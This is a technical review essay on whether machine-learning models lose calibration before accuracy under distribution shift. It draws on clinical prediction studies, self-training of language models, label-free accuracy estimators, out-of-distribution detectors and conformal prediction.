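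Temperature scaling never changes which label a network ranks highest, so the network makes the same mistakes with or without it. But the median ECE on distorted CIFAR-10 images was 0.049 with temperature scaling and 0.127 without it. This complicates using ECE as an alarm, because how soon it crosses a fixed limit depends on how engineers processed the confidence scores as well as on how much damage the shift has done.

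Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes that occur in deployment. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic changes. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them on images such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides from laboratories with different staining methods, and wildlife photographs from new places.

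Calibration under shift depended partly on how the networks were prepared. Networks that started from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on very broad collections of images, were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and their size did not explain the difference. Averaging several networks also helped. For single networks, the most effective method was to include some irrelevant images when fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary images in the calibration set, and these helped even with medical scans. Once they accounted for this, a newer method designed for shifted data did no better than plain temperature scaling.

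But the networks with the best calibration under shift often had worse calibration on familiar data. If a hospital adjusts its network this way, the ECE can start higher and rise less when the scanner changes, so an alarm set to detect a rise may come late or not at all. Accuracy still falls by the same amount, because the adjustment doesn't affect the network's answers. Roschewitz and colleagues compared familiar data with shifted data and did not follow any network through a gradual change, so their benchmark can't show whether calibration or accuracy fails first.

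### Clinical models followed for years

Medicine has better evidence about how prediction models perform over time, because hospitals often use the same model for years and eventually learn what happened to the patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes two long studies.

The first is the nine-year study of kidney injury mentioned earlier. Davis and colleagues built the models from the 2003 records of the United States Department of Veterans Affairs and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The c-statistic (the usual medical name for AUROC in this setting) stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model overestimated risk more and more over time. Over the same period, kidney injury fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* attributes the calibration drift both to this decline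 and to changes in how well patients' characteristics predicted injury.

The second study followed EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, through 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died, so its overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. The c-statistic moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

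The predicted death rate rose because surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients, while the actual death rate fell, probably because surgery and anesthesia were improving. Anyone who looked only at the predictions would have concluded that heart surgery was becoming more dangerous.

Calibration failed in both studies but ranking never collapsed, so neither study shows that calibration fails first. The c-statistic (AUROC) can also be expected to stay stable when a condition becomes rarer, because it doesn't depend on how common the condition is. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to differences between places and times. That is a good reason to check calibration, but it doesn't necessarily mean that calibration will fail earlier.

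Overestimating risk does damage even when a model ranks patients well, as the earlier comparison of heart-disease models showed. If EuroSCORE had overstated every patient's risk by a factor of 2.7, it would have put a 2% chance of dying at more than 5%, and a surgeon might have refused to operate.

In cases like these, the harm starts when calibration fails, so a calibration alarm gives no advance warning. It may still be worth having, because without one a correction can take much longer. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) report in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that a revised EuroSCORE appeared in 2012, about 13 years after the original. They warn that by the time anyone updates a miscalibrated model, it may already have led to wrong decisions and harmed patients.

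When a model predicts a preventable event, useful warnings can make its calibration look worse, a problem that does not arise in the photograph experiments. If doctors respond to a warning and save the patient, the event never happens and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

### A calibration shift with little to show for it

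In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) checked whether a calibration shift had practical consequences. They used about 371,000 cases from two German hospitals. For each hospital, they used older records to train separate models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium, then simulated using the models on later records, up to 2021.

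AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any of the six models, but calibration was less consistent. At the first hospital, the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the ideal at high predicted risks. At the second, the sepsis curve shifted slightly. The kidney-injury curves did not shift at either hospital. ECE did not clearly rise for any of the six models, so an operator who tracked only ECE would have missed the shifts in the curves.

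Alerts also became more frequent at the first hospital. The sepsis model would have raised one for 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, while the share who had sepsis stayed at about 1.7%. Alerts per case of sepsis rose from 7 to 10. False alarms also increased for kidney injury, where calibration had held steady, so the calibration shift may not be the cause. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues instead suspect the growing number of observations in patients' records.

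They then compared the net benefit of the models in different years and found no significant change at the thresholds that matter to clinicians. Net benefit gives credit for each case caught and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. The penalty depends on the alert threshold $t$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{cases caught}}{N} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The threshold for sepsis was about 2.7%, which means a false alarm was treated as about a thirty-sixth as bad as a missed case. At that rate, 53 additional false alarms per 1,000 patients are about as bad as one and a half missed cases. This weighting makes sense if missing sepsis is far worse than an unnecessary check, but nurses who had to answer the additional alerts might have judged the change differently.

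In this study, calibration shifted, but ranking did not later worsen and clinical value did not fall significantly, so the calibration shift was not an early warning of either loss within the study period.

Other medical studies compare only two snapshots. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid-cancer model that kept an AUROC of nearly 0.90 on patients from a different place, but only 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. Because the test was a single comparison, it can't show what would fail next.

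### Four hospital systems in which calibration moved early

The best evidence for the early-warning claim comes from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), which followed four AI systems in everyday use at a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their alert thresholds during that time.

Kopanitsa measured calibration mainly by its slope, the $\beta$ in the mortgage example above. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so actual risks differ less than predicted risks do. The table gives the results from validation, the first six months of use and the period after that.

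| System | AUROC: validation | First six months | Later | Slope: validation | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, patients getting worse on the ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D, risk estimates from CT and MR scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

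In systems A and B, the slope fell clearly in the first six months while AUROC hardly changed, and AUROC fell later. Both failures were seen in this study, unlike in the kidney-injury and EuroSCORE studies, and they came in the order that the early-warning claim predicts. The result held when Kopanitsa defined the early period as three or nine months instead of six. With the three-month definition, the slope had fallen by 0.08 on average and AUROC by 0.01.

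The changes in slope and AUROC are not directly comparable, because a slope can easily change by 0.1, while a 0.1 change in AUROC would be severe. A fairer comparison is the share of each measure's eventual decline that occurred in the first six months. For system A, this was 43% for the slope and 25% for AUROC, and for system B it was 43% and 20%. Calibration declined sooner in both systems, though its lead was smaller than the raw figures suggest. For system C, both measures were about halfway through their decline, so calibration had no lead.

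System D is, for practical purposes, a counterexample. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, the largest early drop of the four systems, while the confidence interval for its calibration slope still included 1. An operator waiting for clear evidence that the slope differed from 1 would have had no warning, even though the system's ranking was probably already getting worse.

The hospital could have used the warning in the cases where it came early. Outcomes were known within three days for system A and within two weeks for system B, so a calibration check could have alerted the hospital months before most of the loss in ranking. Outcomes took up to eight weeks for system C and up to 30 days for system D.

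Even for A and B, calibration loss may not be a separate, earlier stage of failure. Both systems increasingly made predictions without recent vital signs or laboratory results, and slopes were lower when more inputs were missing. Missing information would also make the ranking worse, so the slope may just be a more sensitive measure of the same problem. That would be enough for a useful alarm, but it gives less reason to expect calibration to fail before accuracy when the cause is something other than missing data.

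The study also did not measure patient outcomes. Systems A and B alerted staff when predicted risk crossed a threshold, so miscalibration could have changed which patients received attention from the beginning. Calibration worsened before ranking did, but not necessarily before any harm occurred. The study covered four systems from one organization, and only two clearly fit the pattern, so the result needs to be replicated elsewhere.

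### Models trained on their own output

The most explicit claim about whether calibration or accuracy fails first comes from research on language models. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, by Du, Wu and colleagues, proposes a rule for predicting when accuracy will fall. They worked mainly with Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. In the central experiment, they first trained it on school mathematics problems written by people. The model then produced new problems and solutions, which were not checked for errors. They trained again on a mix of 30% synthetic and 70% human-written material, and repeated the process with fresh output from each new model.

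| Stage | Share of problems solved | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before any synthetic data | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| After the first iteration | 23.8% | 0.14 |
| After the second | 21.3% | 0.21 |
| After the third | 18.9% | 0.28 |

On these figures, calibration worsened before accuracy did. ECE rose by 75% in the first iteration, while accuracy barely changed until the second. The overconfidence gap rose from 0.05 to 0.11, which means that average confidence rose from about 29% to 35%. Du and colleagues report that a rise of at least 50% in ECE predicted a significant fall in accuracy at the next iteration with 91% precision and 87% recall.

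But the same paper reports a different accuracy for what appears to be the same condition. Its main results table gives 19.3%, not 23.8%, for Pythia-6.9B on the same mathematics problems with 30% synthetic data after one iteration. Two more tables repeat the 19.3%, and the paper describes the drop as statistically significant. The test has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of each accuracy is only about 1.2 points, and chance is unlikely to explain a 4.5-point difference.

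If the 19.3% figure is right, calibration did not fail before accuracy, because accuracy fell by 4.8 points in the same iteration in which ECE rose by 6. Nearly all of the wider gap between confidence and accuracy would also come from the fall in accuracy, since a gap of 0.11 and an accuracy of 19.3% imply an average confidence of about 30%, barely above where it started. The model would also have had to recover to 21.3% in the second iteration before getting worse again, which doesn't fit the paper's account of damage that builds up. Perhaps the two experiments differed in some way that the paper doesn't mention. The evidence that calibration fails first therefore depends on which table is correct.

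The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the length of the lead, with two to three generations in its summary of findings and one to two iterations in its conclusion. An experiment with three iterations can't show a lead of three, because the earliest possible warning comes after the first.

The 91% and 87% are difficult to assess without the counts behind them. Du and colleagues say they checked the rule across all their experiments, but most of their roughly 300 training runs stopped after one iteration and had no next iteration to predict. The runs that continued covered three proportions of synthetic data on two tasks. Each of these six combinations gave two chances to test a warning, or twelve in total, not counting repeated runs. They also seem to have chosen the 50% threshold using the same experiments. In the one series they report in full, accuracy fell in both later iterations,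 so always predicting a fall would have been right both times.

Even if the result is sound, it concerns a different kind of shift from the others in this section, because the model changed while the test questions stayed the same. It might be useful to a developer who retrains a model repeatedly, but less so to a hospital that runs an unchanged model on new patients.

### An attempt to find the same order

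In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested whether calibration gets worse before accuracy in this kind of training. They used a newer, smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers, with no human-written answers mixed in. After every round, they gave it the same 600 multiple-choice questions on other subjects. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

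The success criteria, set before the main runs, included a minimum change of 0.02. One seed supported the hypothesis, and the other two were inconclusive because calibration had changed too little. Accuracy did not get significantly worse in any run, and the average went from 57.3% to 56.7%. So even in the supporting seed, calibration got worse without a significant later fall in accuracy, though five rounds may have been too few for one to appear.

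This is the closest available check on the Pythia experiment, and the reported pattern did not appear. However, it used a different model, a different share of synthetic data and a different kind of test. The Pythia models were tested on the same kind of task they were trained on.

Sumit and colleagues found that calibration worsened while overall accuracy hardly changed. The original model's average confidence was already 96%, which left little room for it to rise, so they first corrected the overconfidence with temperature scaling and measured the change from there. After five rounds, the overconfidence gap had grown by about 5 points. Accuracy on the fifth of answers with the highest confidence fell from 87% to 80%, so someone who relied on the model only when it was very confident would have noticed a difference.

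Most of the extra confidence came from the way they trained the model and not from lost knowledge. In principle, a model that trains on exact samples of its own output has no reason to become more confident. If $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$, then the average push on the parameters is

$$E_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

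Training on a sampled answer makes the model more likely to give that answer, but on average these effects cancel out. Two common shortcuts upset this balance. The model was trained on every answer twice, which shifted it too far towards the one it had happened to sample. The sampling method also left out unlikely words, so the sampled answers didn't reflect all of the model's uncertainty. When Sumit and colleagues removed both shortcuts, in a run with a single seed, the uncertainty in the model's generated answers stayed level.

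Their results also allow a test of the 50% rule. In the standard version, ECE rose from about 0.07 after the initial correction to 0.09, an increase of less than a quarter, so the rule would rightly have given no warning. In another version, half of each round's training answers were reference answers from the original datasets, a standard way to protect a model from its own errors. ECE rose by about 160%, to 0.19. Because the rise was above 100%, the rule would have given its most serious warning, that accuracy was about to fall. But accuracy was 56.9%, almost the same as at the start. The model had become underconfident, and ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

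Sumit and colleagues mention a more favorable result. In a 2026 study of models that learn one task after another, Shihab and colleagues found that uncertainty coverage fell several steps before accuracy. Coverage usually means how often a model's set of plausible answers contains the right one. It is related to calibration, and the finding suggests that calibration can fail before accuracy in some kinds of training.

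### The claim that calibration degrades faster

Despite this thin evidence, some writers treat it as established that calibration fails first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a long survey of fast decision models, states as a general pattern that calibration degrades faster than accuracy under distribution shift. The passage cites no measurements of either rate. It gives a hypothetical model that stays 90% accurate while its ECE rises from 3% to 15%, and a worked example with invented figures. The one experimental study cited in the passage is about repairing calibration with as few as 50 labeled examples.

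The worked example is about a filter for unsafe social media posts. At first 20% of posts are unsafe, and later 35% are. The filter stays the same, so it now underestimates the risk:

| Filter's estimate that a post is unsafe | Actual share unsafe, before | Actual share unsafe, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Roitman calculates that ECE rises from 0.01 to 0.15 and says that accuracy drops only modestly. Both statements hold if the four groups are equally large and the filter blocks every post with an estimate above 0.5, in which case accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. But equal groups would mean that half of posts were unsafe at the start, not 20%. Since even the lowest group is 21% unsafe, an overall rate near 20% is possible only if almost every post belongs to it. The filter then lets nearly everything through,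 and its accuracy falls from about 79% to 65%, the same 14 points by which ECE rises.

With equal groups, accuracy changes little because the filter blocks fewer harmless posts by mistake, which nearly offsets the additional unsafe posts it misses. But the share of posts passed as safe that are actually unsafe rises from 30% to 47%, at the same time as the filter loses calibration.

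## Can a loss of calibration be noticed without knowing the right answers?

Accuracy equals mean confidence minus the overconfidence gap, and an operator without labels can measure only mean confidence. A monitor that tracks confidence is therefore reliable only while the model stays calibrated.

To notice a loss of calibration, an operator needs a second estimate of accuracy that doesn't assume the model's confidence is reliable. Researchers have proposed several ways to make this estimate, and each relies on an assumption about how the data changed instead of on labels.

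As long as a model stays calibrated, its errors can be estimated from its confidence alone. Suppose a hospital model raises alerts for 200 patients, with an average predicted risk of 0.30, and raises none for another 1,800, with an average risk of 0.02. If those risks are calibrated, about 60 alerts are correct and 140 are false, and the model misses about 36 cases, so it catches about 63% of them. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can estimate any performance measure based on such counts.

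The effect of chance is also easy to calculate. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 independent answers at confidence 0.90, its accuracy on them will fall between about 88% and 92% in 19 cases out of 20. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derive valid confidence intervals for this kind of estimate. But these intervals account only for chance, not for miscalibration. If the model is right 75% of the time at confidence 0.90, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong value, 90%.

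### Four ways to estimate accuracy without labels

The simplest way to estimate accuracy on new data is to use the model's mean confidence, which assumes that the two are equal. Difference of confidences, a method from a 2021 paper by Guillory and colleagues, takes the model's accuracy on old, labeled data and subtracts the drop in mean confidence between the old data and the new. Suppose a model was 90% accurate on the old data with a mean confidence of 94%, and its mean confidence on the new data is 87%. The first method gives an estimate of 87%, and the second gives 90 − 7 = 83%.

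The second estimate corrects for the model's earlier overconfidence of 4 points, but it assumes that this gap hasn't changed. Neither estimate can reveal a loss of calibration, because both assume that none has occurred.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) does better by counting low-confidence answers. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of the old data. The operator finds the confidence below which 10% of the old answers fall and uses it as a threshold. If 27% of the new answers fall below that threshold, the estimated error rate is 27% and the estimated accuracy is 73%. If the mean confidence on the same answers is 0.85, the two estimates together suggest that the model is overconfident by 12 points.

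ATC's estimate is exact when there are as many right answers below the threshold as wrong answers above it. The operator chose the threshold to make these numbers equal on the old data. On the new data, the 27% below the threshold might consist of 19 points of wrong answers and 8 of right ones. If another 8 points of wrong answers lie above the threshold, the true error rate is 27%, which matches ATC's estimate. If 15 points do, the true rate is 34%, but ATC still estimates 27%. ATC therefore underestimates the error rate when the shift adds more wrong answers above the threshold than right answers below it.

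Density-ratio reweighting uses the old labels again. It gives each old example a weight according to how much more common that kind of input has become, and then calculates the error rate with those weights:

$$\text{new error rate} = E_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} \times \mathbb{1}[\text{wrong}]\right].$$

The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\text{wrong}]$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the clinic example from the first section, 5% of visitors are sick and 13.5% have the cough. A visitor with the cough has a 30% chance of being sick, and one without it has a 1.2% chance. A model that must label each visitor "sick" or "healthy" will label everyone healthy and be wrong 5% of the time. If the share of visitors with the cough rises to 24%, earlier visitors with the cough get a weight of 24/13.5, or about 1.8, and earlier visitors without it get about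 0.9. The estimated error rate rises to 8%.

This is correct under covariate shift, where the right answer for a given input stays the same. It also requires that every kind of new input appeared in the old data, because reweighting can't make up for missing examples. Białek and colleagues developed their method for yes-or-no predictions from tables of data under this kind of shift.

Garg and colleagues compared all four approaches. For reweighting, they used a simple form that groups examples by the model's confidence instead of by their full inputs. They first calibrated each model on old data with temperature scaling. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy on average, in percentage points. The ATC figures are for the version that uses confidence as its score.

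| Change in the data | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | Reweighting | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, distorted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet photographs, distorted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 14.5 |
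| Nonliving things, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 31.5 | 20.1 |

The mean-confidence method's error is, by definition, the size of the overconfidence gap, so its column shows how much calibration was lost. The ATC column shows how much of that loss went undetected. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, ATC cut the average error from 11.9 points to 4.3. So a method that uses no labels can detect much of a loss of calibration, at least on changes like these.

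The last two rows show where it fails. A subgroup here might be a breed within the category "dog", so the network is tested on breeds that were not in its training data, although the correct label was. Even the best method in those rows was off by 14 to 20 points. A version of ATC that computes its score from all of the model's probabilities, not only the highest one, did better but was still off by 11 and 18 points.

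Another approach is to train two networks from different random starting points and use their rate of disagreement as the estimated error rate. It usually came second to ATC on photographs, but on Amazon reviews its estimate was off by 17.9 points. The two networks presumably shared many of their mistakes or disagreed for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and an operator without labels couldn't detect either problem.

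Tuning a method on known shifts helps only partly. Garg and colleagues fitted a correction for the difference-of-confidences method, using labeled examples of distorted images from familiar subgroups. The correction reduced the average error on new subgroups of living things from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC reached 10.2 without one.

Nobody has a general explanation of why the ATC threshold transfers as well as it does. Garg and colleagues prove that it works exactly in a toy problem with two features, where one always reveals the answer and the other is only correlated with the answer. ATC's estimates stay accurate when the second feature becomes less reliable. But if the values of the first feature become less extreme, ATC overestimates the model's accuracy.

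Kivimäki and colleagues tested estimators on artificial data under covariate shift and found that mean confidence, a simple method, beat more complex ones in many cases, though the ranking depended heavily on the case. This is consistent with the results from Garg and colleagues, since mean confidence can only do well where the gap between confidence and accuracy stays small. It is hard for an operator to know in advance which case applies.

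### Unusual inputs and harmful changes

Some monitors only flag inputs that look unlike the training data, without estimating accuracy. This is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a standard baseline in 2016 that uses the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the detector flags an input if the highest probability is low. That probability is the classifier's confidence, so the method assumes that models are less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

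Hospital records are a hard test of that assumption. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using two datasets of about 21,000 and 38,000 stays. They left certain groups out of the training data, such as newborns, patients with epilepsy or people admitted for planned treatment, and then checked whether the models were less certain about these patients than about familiar ones. Most of the models predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of around 0.84, but almost none of the new groups could be identified from the models' uncertainty. The main exception was newborns, whose records differed most from the rest.

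Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most models became worse at flagging the corrupted records as the corruption grew, and eventually did far worse than random guessing, so they were more confident about corrupted records than about real ones. Two simple models of the input data, which ignore the prediction task, did better on corrupted records. They were also the best at telling the two collections apart, but they too missed most of the unusual patient groups.

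Missing an unusual patient matters only if the model's prediction for that patient is worse. Inputs can also change a great deal without making the model's predictions worse. Suppose 80% of a model's cases are routine, with a 5% error rate, and 20% are difficult, with a 30% error rate, so the overall error rate is 10%. If the share of difficult cases rises to 40%, the error rate rises to 15%. If it falls to zero, the error rate falls to 5%. Both changes shift the same share of cases, so a monitor that measures only the size of the change would give the same result for both. Monitoring the model's confidence can distinguish them if the model is calibrated on both kinds of case, because mean confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.85 in the first and rises to 0.95 in the second.

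Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, try to detect only harmful changes. They study tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on millions of artificial tables. Such a model takes a table of labeled rows along with some new rows, and predicts the new labels without further training. Their monitor, CALD, works as follows:

1. The operator sets aside some familiar rows with known labels, called the anchor set, and collects a batch of new rows without labels.
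2. The software briefly retrains the last part of the model on two goals at once. The model should be right on the anchor set, and it should contradict its own earlier predictions on the new batch.
3. The software measures how well the model does on the anchor set afterwards. If the new rows resemble the anchor rows, the two goals conflict and performance on the anchor set suffers. If the new rows are unlike them, the model can do both.
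4. The operator compares the result with the results for 50 familiar batches, and an alarm goes off if the model did unusually well on the anchor set.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 14 shifts. They classed the seven that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points as harmful and the other seven as benign. The table gives simple averages of their published rates for each group. TabICL and TabPFN are the two foundation models.

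| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance (distance from the training data) | 65% | 61% |
| MMD (a general test for different distributions) | 94% | 17% |

MMD had a high detection rate, but it also raised an alarm for most benign shifts. CALD with TabICL balanced detection and false alarms better, but its advantage over maximum softmax probability is small and depends on a single dataset, a census table on which accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift. CALD never raised an alarm there, while the softmax detector always did. Without that dataset, the softmax detector raised no alarm on 52% of benign batches, compared with 50% for CALD.

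Some of these false alarms are more excusable than others. On a bank-marketing dataset, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just short of the limit for a harmful shift, and CALD almost always gave an alarm, which many operators would have wanted. On a dataset about diabetes patients, CALD gave an alarm for at least 92% of batches even though accuracy improved by 2.3 points.

The theory behind CALD guarantees detection only if the new inputs are extremely different from the old ones. Nguyen and colleagues checked this condition on ten benchmarks, and none met it. They also prove a limit on false alarms, but it doesn't apply to the results in the table because they chose one of the retraining settings using data they knew had shifted. With a fixed setting, performance was similar on average.

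Nguyen and colleagues propose a second signal, the drop in the model's confidence, to separate harm from mere novelty. They prove that this drop approximates the drop in accuracy under three main assumptions. The model must be calibrated on familiar data. The new batch must be a mixture of familiar rows and rows so strange that the model gives the same prediction for all of them. The model's confidence in that prediction must match how often that prediction is right. The last assumption is about calibration after the shift, and they acknowledge that nobody can check it without labels.

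The definition of the second signal also builds in an error. It starts from the average probability that the model gives to the right answer on the anchor set, and subtracts the average confidence on the new batch. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, always with confidence 0.80, and is right 80% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the average probability it gives to the right answer is only

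$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

The signal is therefore 0.68 − 0.80 = −0.12 before anything has changed. If accuracy and confidence both fell to 0.70, the signal would still be negative, at −0.02. Subtracting the new confidence from the old would remove the error, but that is the difference of confidences again.

The combined monitor raises an alarm only if both signals are triggered. This can reduce false alarms but can't catch any shift that the first signal missed. If a harmful shift leaves confidence high, the second signal would also block a correct alarm from the first.

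### When the right answers change and the inputs don't

One kind of failure has no solution without labels, however good the method. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Then the right answer changes for 20% of inputs, all of which the model used to get right, while the inputs stay the same. Accuracy falls to 70%, but the model still gives the same answers with the same confidence, so its mean confidence doesn't change. The share of answers below the ATC threshold also stays the same, every weight in the reweighting method is 1, and two networks disagree as often as before. A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs can't detect the drop in accuracy, because neither has changed.

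Guan, Bates and Zhou note in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025) that new clinical guidelines can cause this kind of concept drift by changing the diagnosis for a patient whose features are the same.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that estimating accuracy without labels is as hard as solving the new task. Even someone who knows everything about the old data and the full distribution of the new inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift settle how likely each answer is for each new input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier for the new data.

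So no single method works for every kind of shift, even when the inputs change. In the clinic, the share of visitors with the cough rose from 13.5% to 24%. If this happened because more people with harmless coughs decided to come in, 30% of those with the cough are still sick, and reweighting correctly gives an error rate of 8%. But the same rise would occur in an outbreak in which 20% of visitors are sick. The model calls everyone healthy, so it would then be wrong 20% of the time. The records of who is coughing are identical in both cases, so a method that gives the right estimate in one must give the wrong one in the other. The operator has to know from another source whether there is an outbreak.

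Nguyen and colleagues tested this limit with the TabPFN version of CALD. On ten datasets, they changed the right answers but not the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the datasets, the monitor's AUROC for detecting the change stayed within 0.03 of its value when nothing had changed. On the tenth, a dataset about forest types, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because their method of selecting rows had also slightly altered the inputs.

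They also ran the opposite test by changing how common each answer was. This barely affected accuracy, but the monitor detected it with an AUROC of 0.92 or higher on seven of the ten datasets. So the monitor reacted strongly to fairly harmless changes, even though it had missed changes that ruined the model. A few dozen labeled answers would have revealed any of the changes it missed.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

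Some systems give a set of possible answers instead of relying on a single confidence score. In conformal prediction, an operator chooses a target such as 90%, and the method builds sets that contain the right answer at least that often. The share of sets that contain the right answer is called coverage. In the usual version, the operator uses labeled examples to find a cut-off that the model's probability for the right answer exceeds in 90% of cases. The set for each new input then includes every answer with a probability above that cut-off.

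The guarantee holds even if the model is miscalibrated. But it requires the labeled examples and the new inputs to be interchangeable, meaning that nobody could tell from the data which came first, and distribution shift breaks this condition.

Doula (2026) proves in *Conformal Calibration Transfer* that no method can restore the guarantee for every possible shift without new labels, unless its sets are nearly useless. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the target is 90%. Without new labels, the operator can't rule out that the first answer is right for every new input, so the sets must include it at least 90% of the time. The same is true of each of the other nine, so the sets must contain at least nine answers on average. An operator could meet the target without a model by listing all ten answers 90% of the time and none otherwise.

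A method needs an assumption to do better. Doula considers a company that replaces a sensor and can run the old and new ones side by side for a while. The paired readings need no labels, since both show the same object. Software learns from these pairs to convert old labeled readings into imitations of new ones, and the operator calibrates on the imitations. The method then compares the model's uncertainty on real and imitation readings. If the target allows 10% of sets to miss the right answer and the measured mismatch is 4 points, the operator calibrates for 6% instead.

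This works if the model's uncertainty reflects nearly all of the extra difficulty of the real readings. Doula states this assumption and reports reliable coverage on distorted photographs and on a switch from radar to color images. But if the new sensor makes the model confidently wrong, the measured mismatch will be too small and coverage will fall below the target. The method has the same weakness as mean confidence, though it adds a margin of safety when uncertainty rises.

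Coverage can also fail when the data stay the same and only the model's settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, on four sets of questions with fixed answer options. They varied quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which makes the model's probabilities more or less extreme. Operators often change these two settings after testing. The study used three levels of quantization and four temperatures, for twelve combinations.

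They then fixed the deployed models at the coarsest quantization and lowest temperature, and calibrated under each of the twelve combinations with a target of 90%.

| Questions | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

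On MMLU-Pro, the sets contained the right answer only about half the time in the worst case, even though the questions and the trained models stayed the same. On a fourth benchmark, about operating a phone, the average effect was only a few points.

An invented example shows how temperature can do this. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the cut-off is 0.25, so the set contains the first two answers. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. They become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the set now contains only the first answer. The ranking hasn't changed, so the model's top answer is right as often as before, but the set now misses the second answer whenever that answer is right.

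A lower temperature makes the model more confident, so an operator who watches for falling confidence would be misled. An alarm for any change in confidence would probably go off, but it couldn't show whether the model had improved or only become more confident.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tried to separate the effects of quantization and temperature, but when they held the deployed temperature fixed, they still averaged over calibrations at all four temperatures. Their averages therefore don't show how much of the damage quantization causes by itself. With the deployed quantization fixed and results averaged over deployed temperatures, worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14 varied widely between models, from 22% to 89%.

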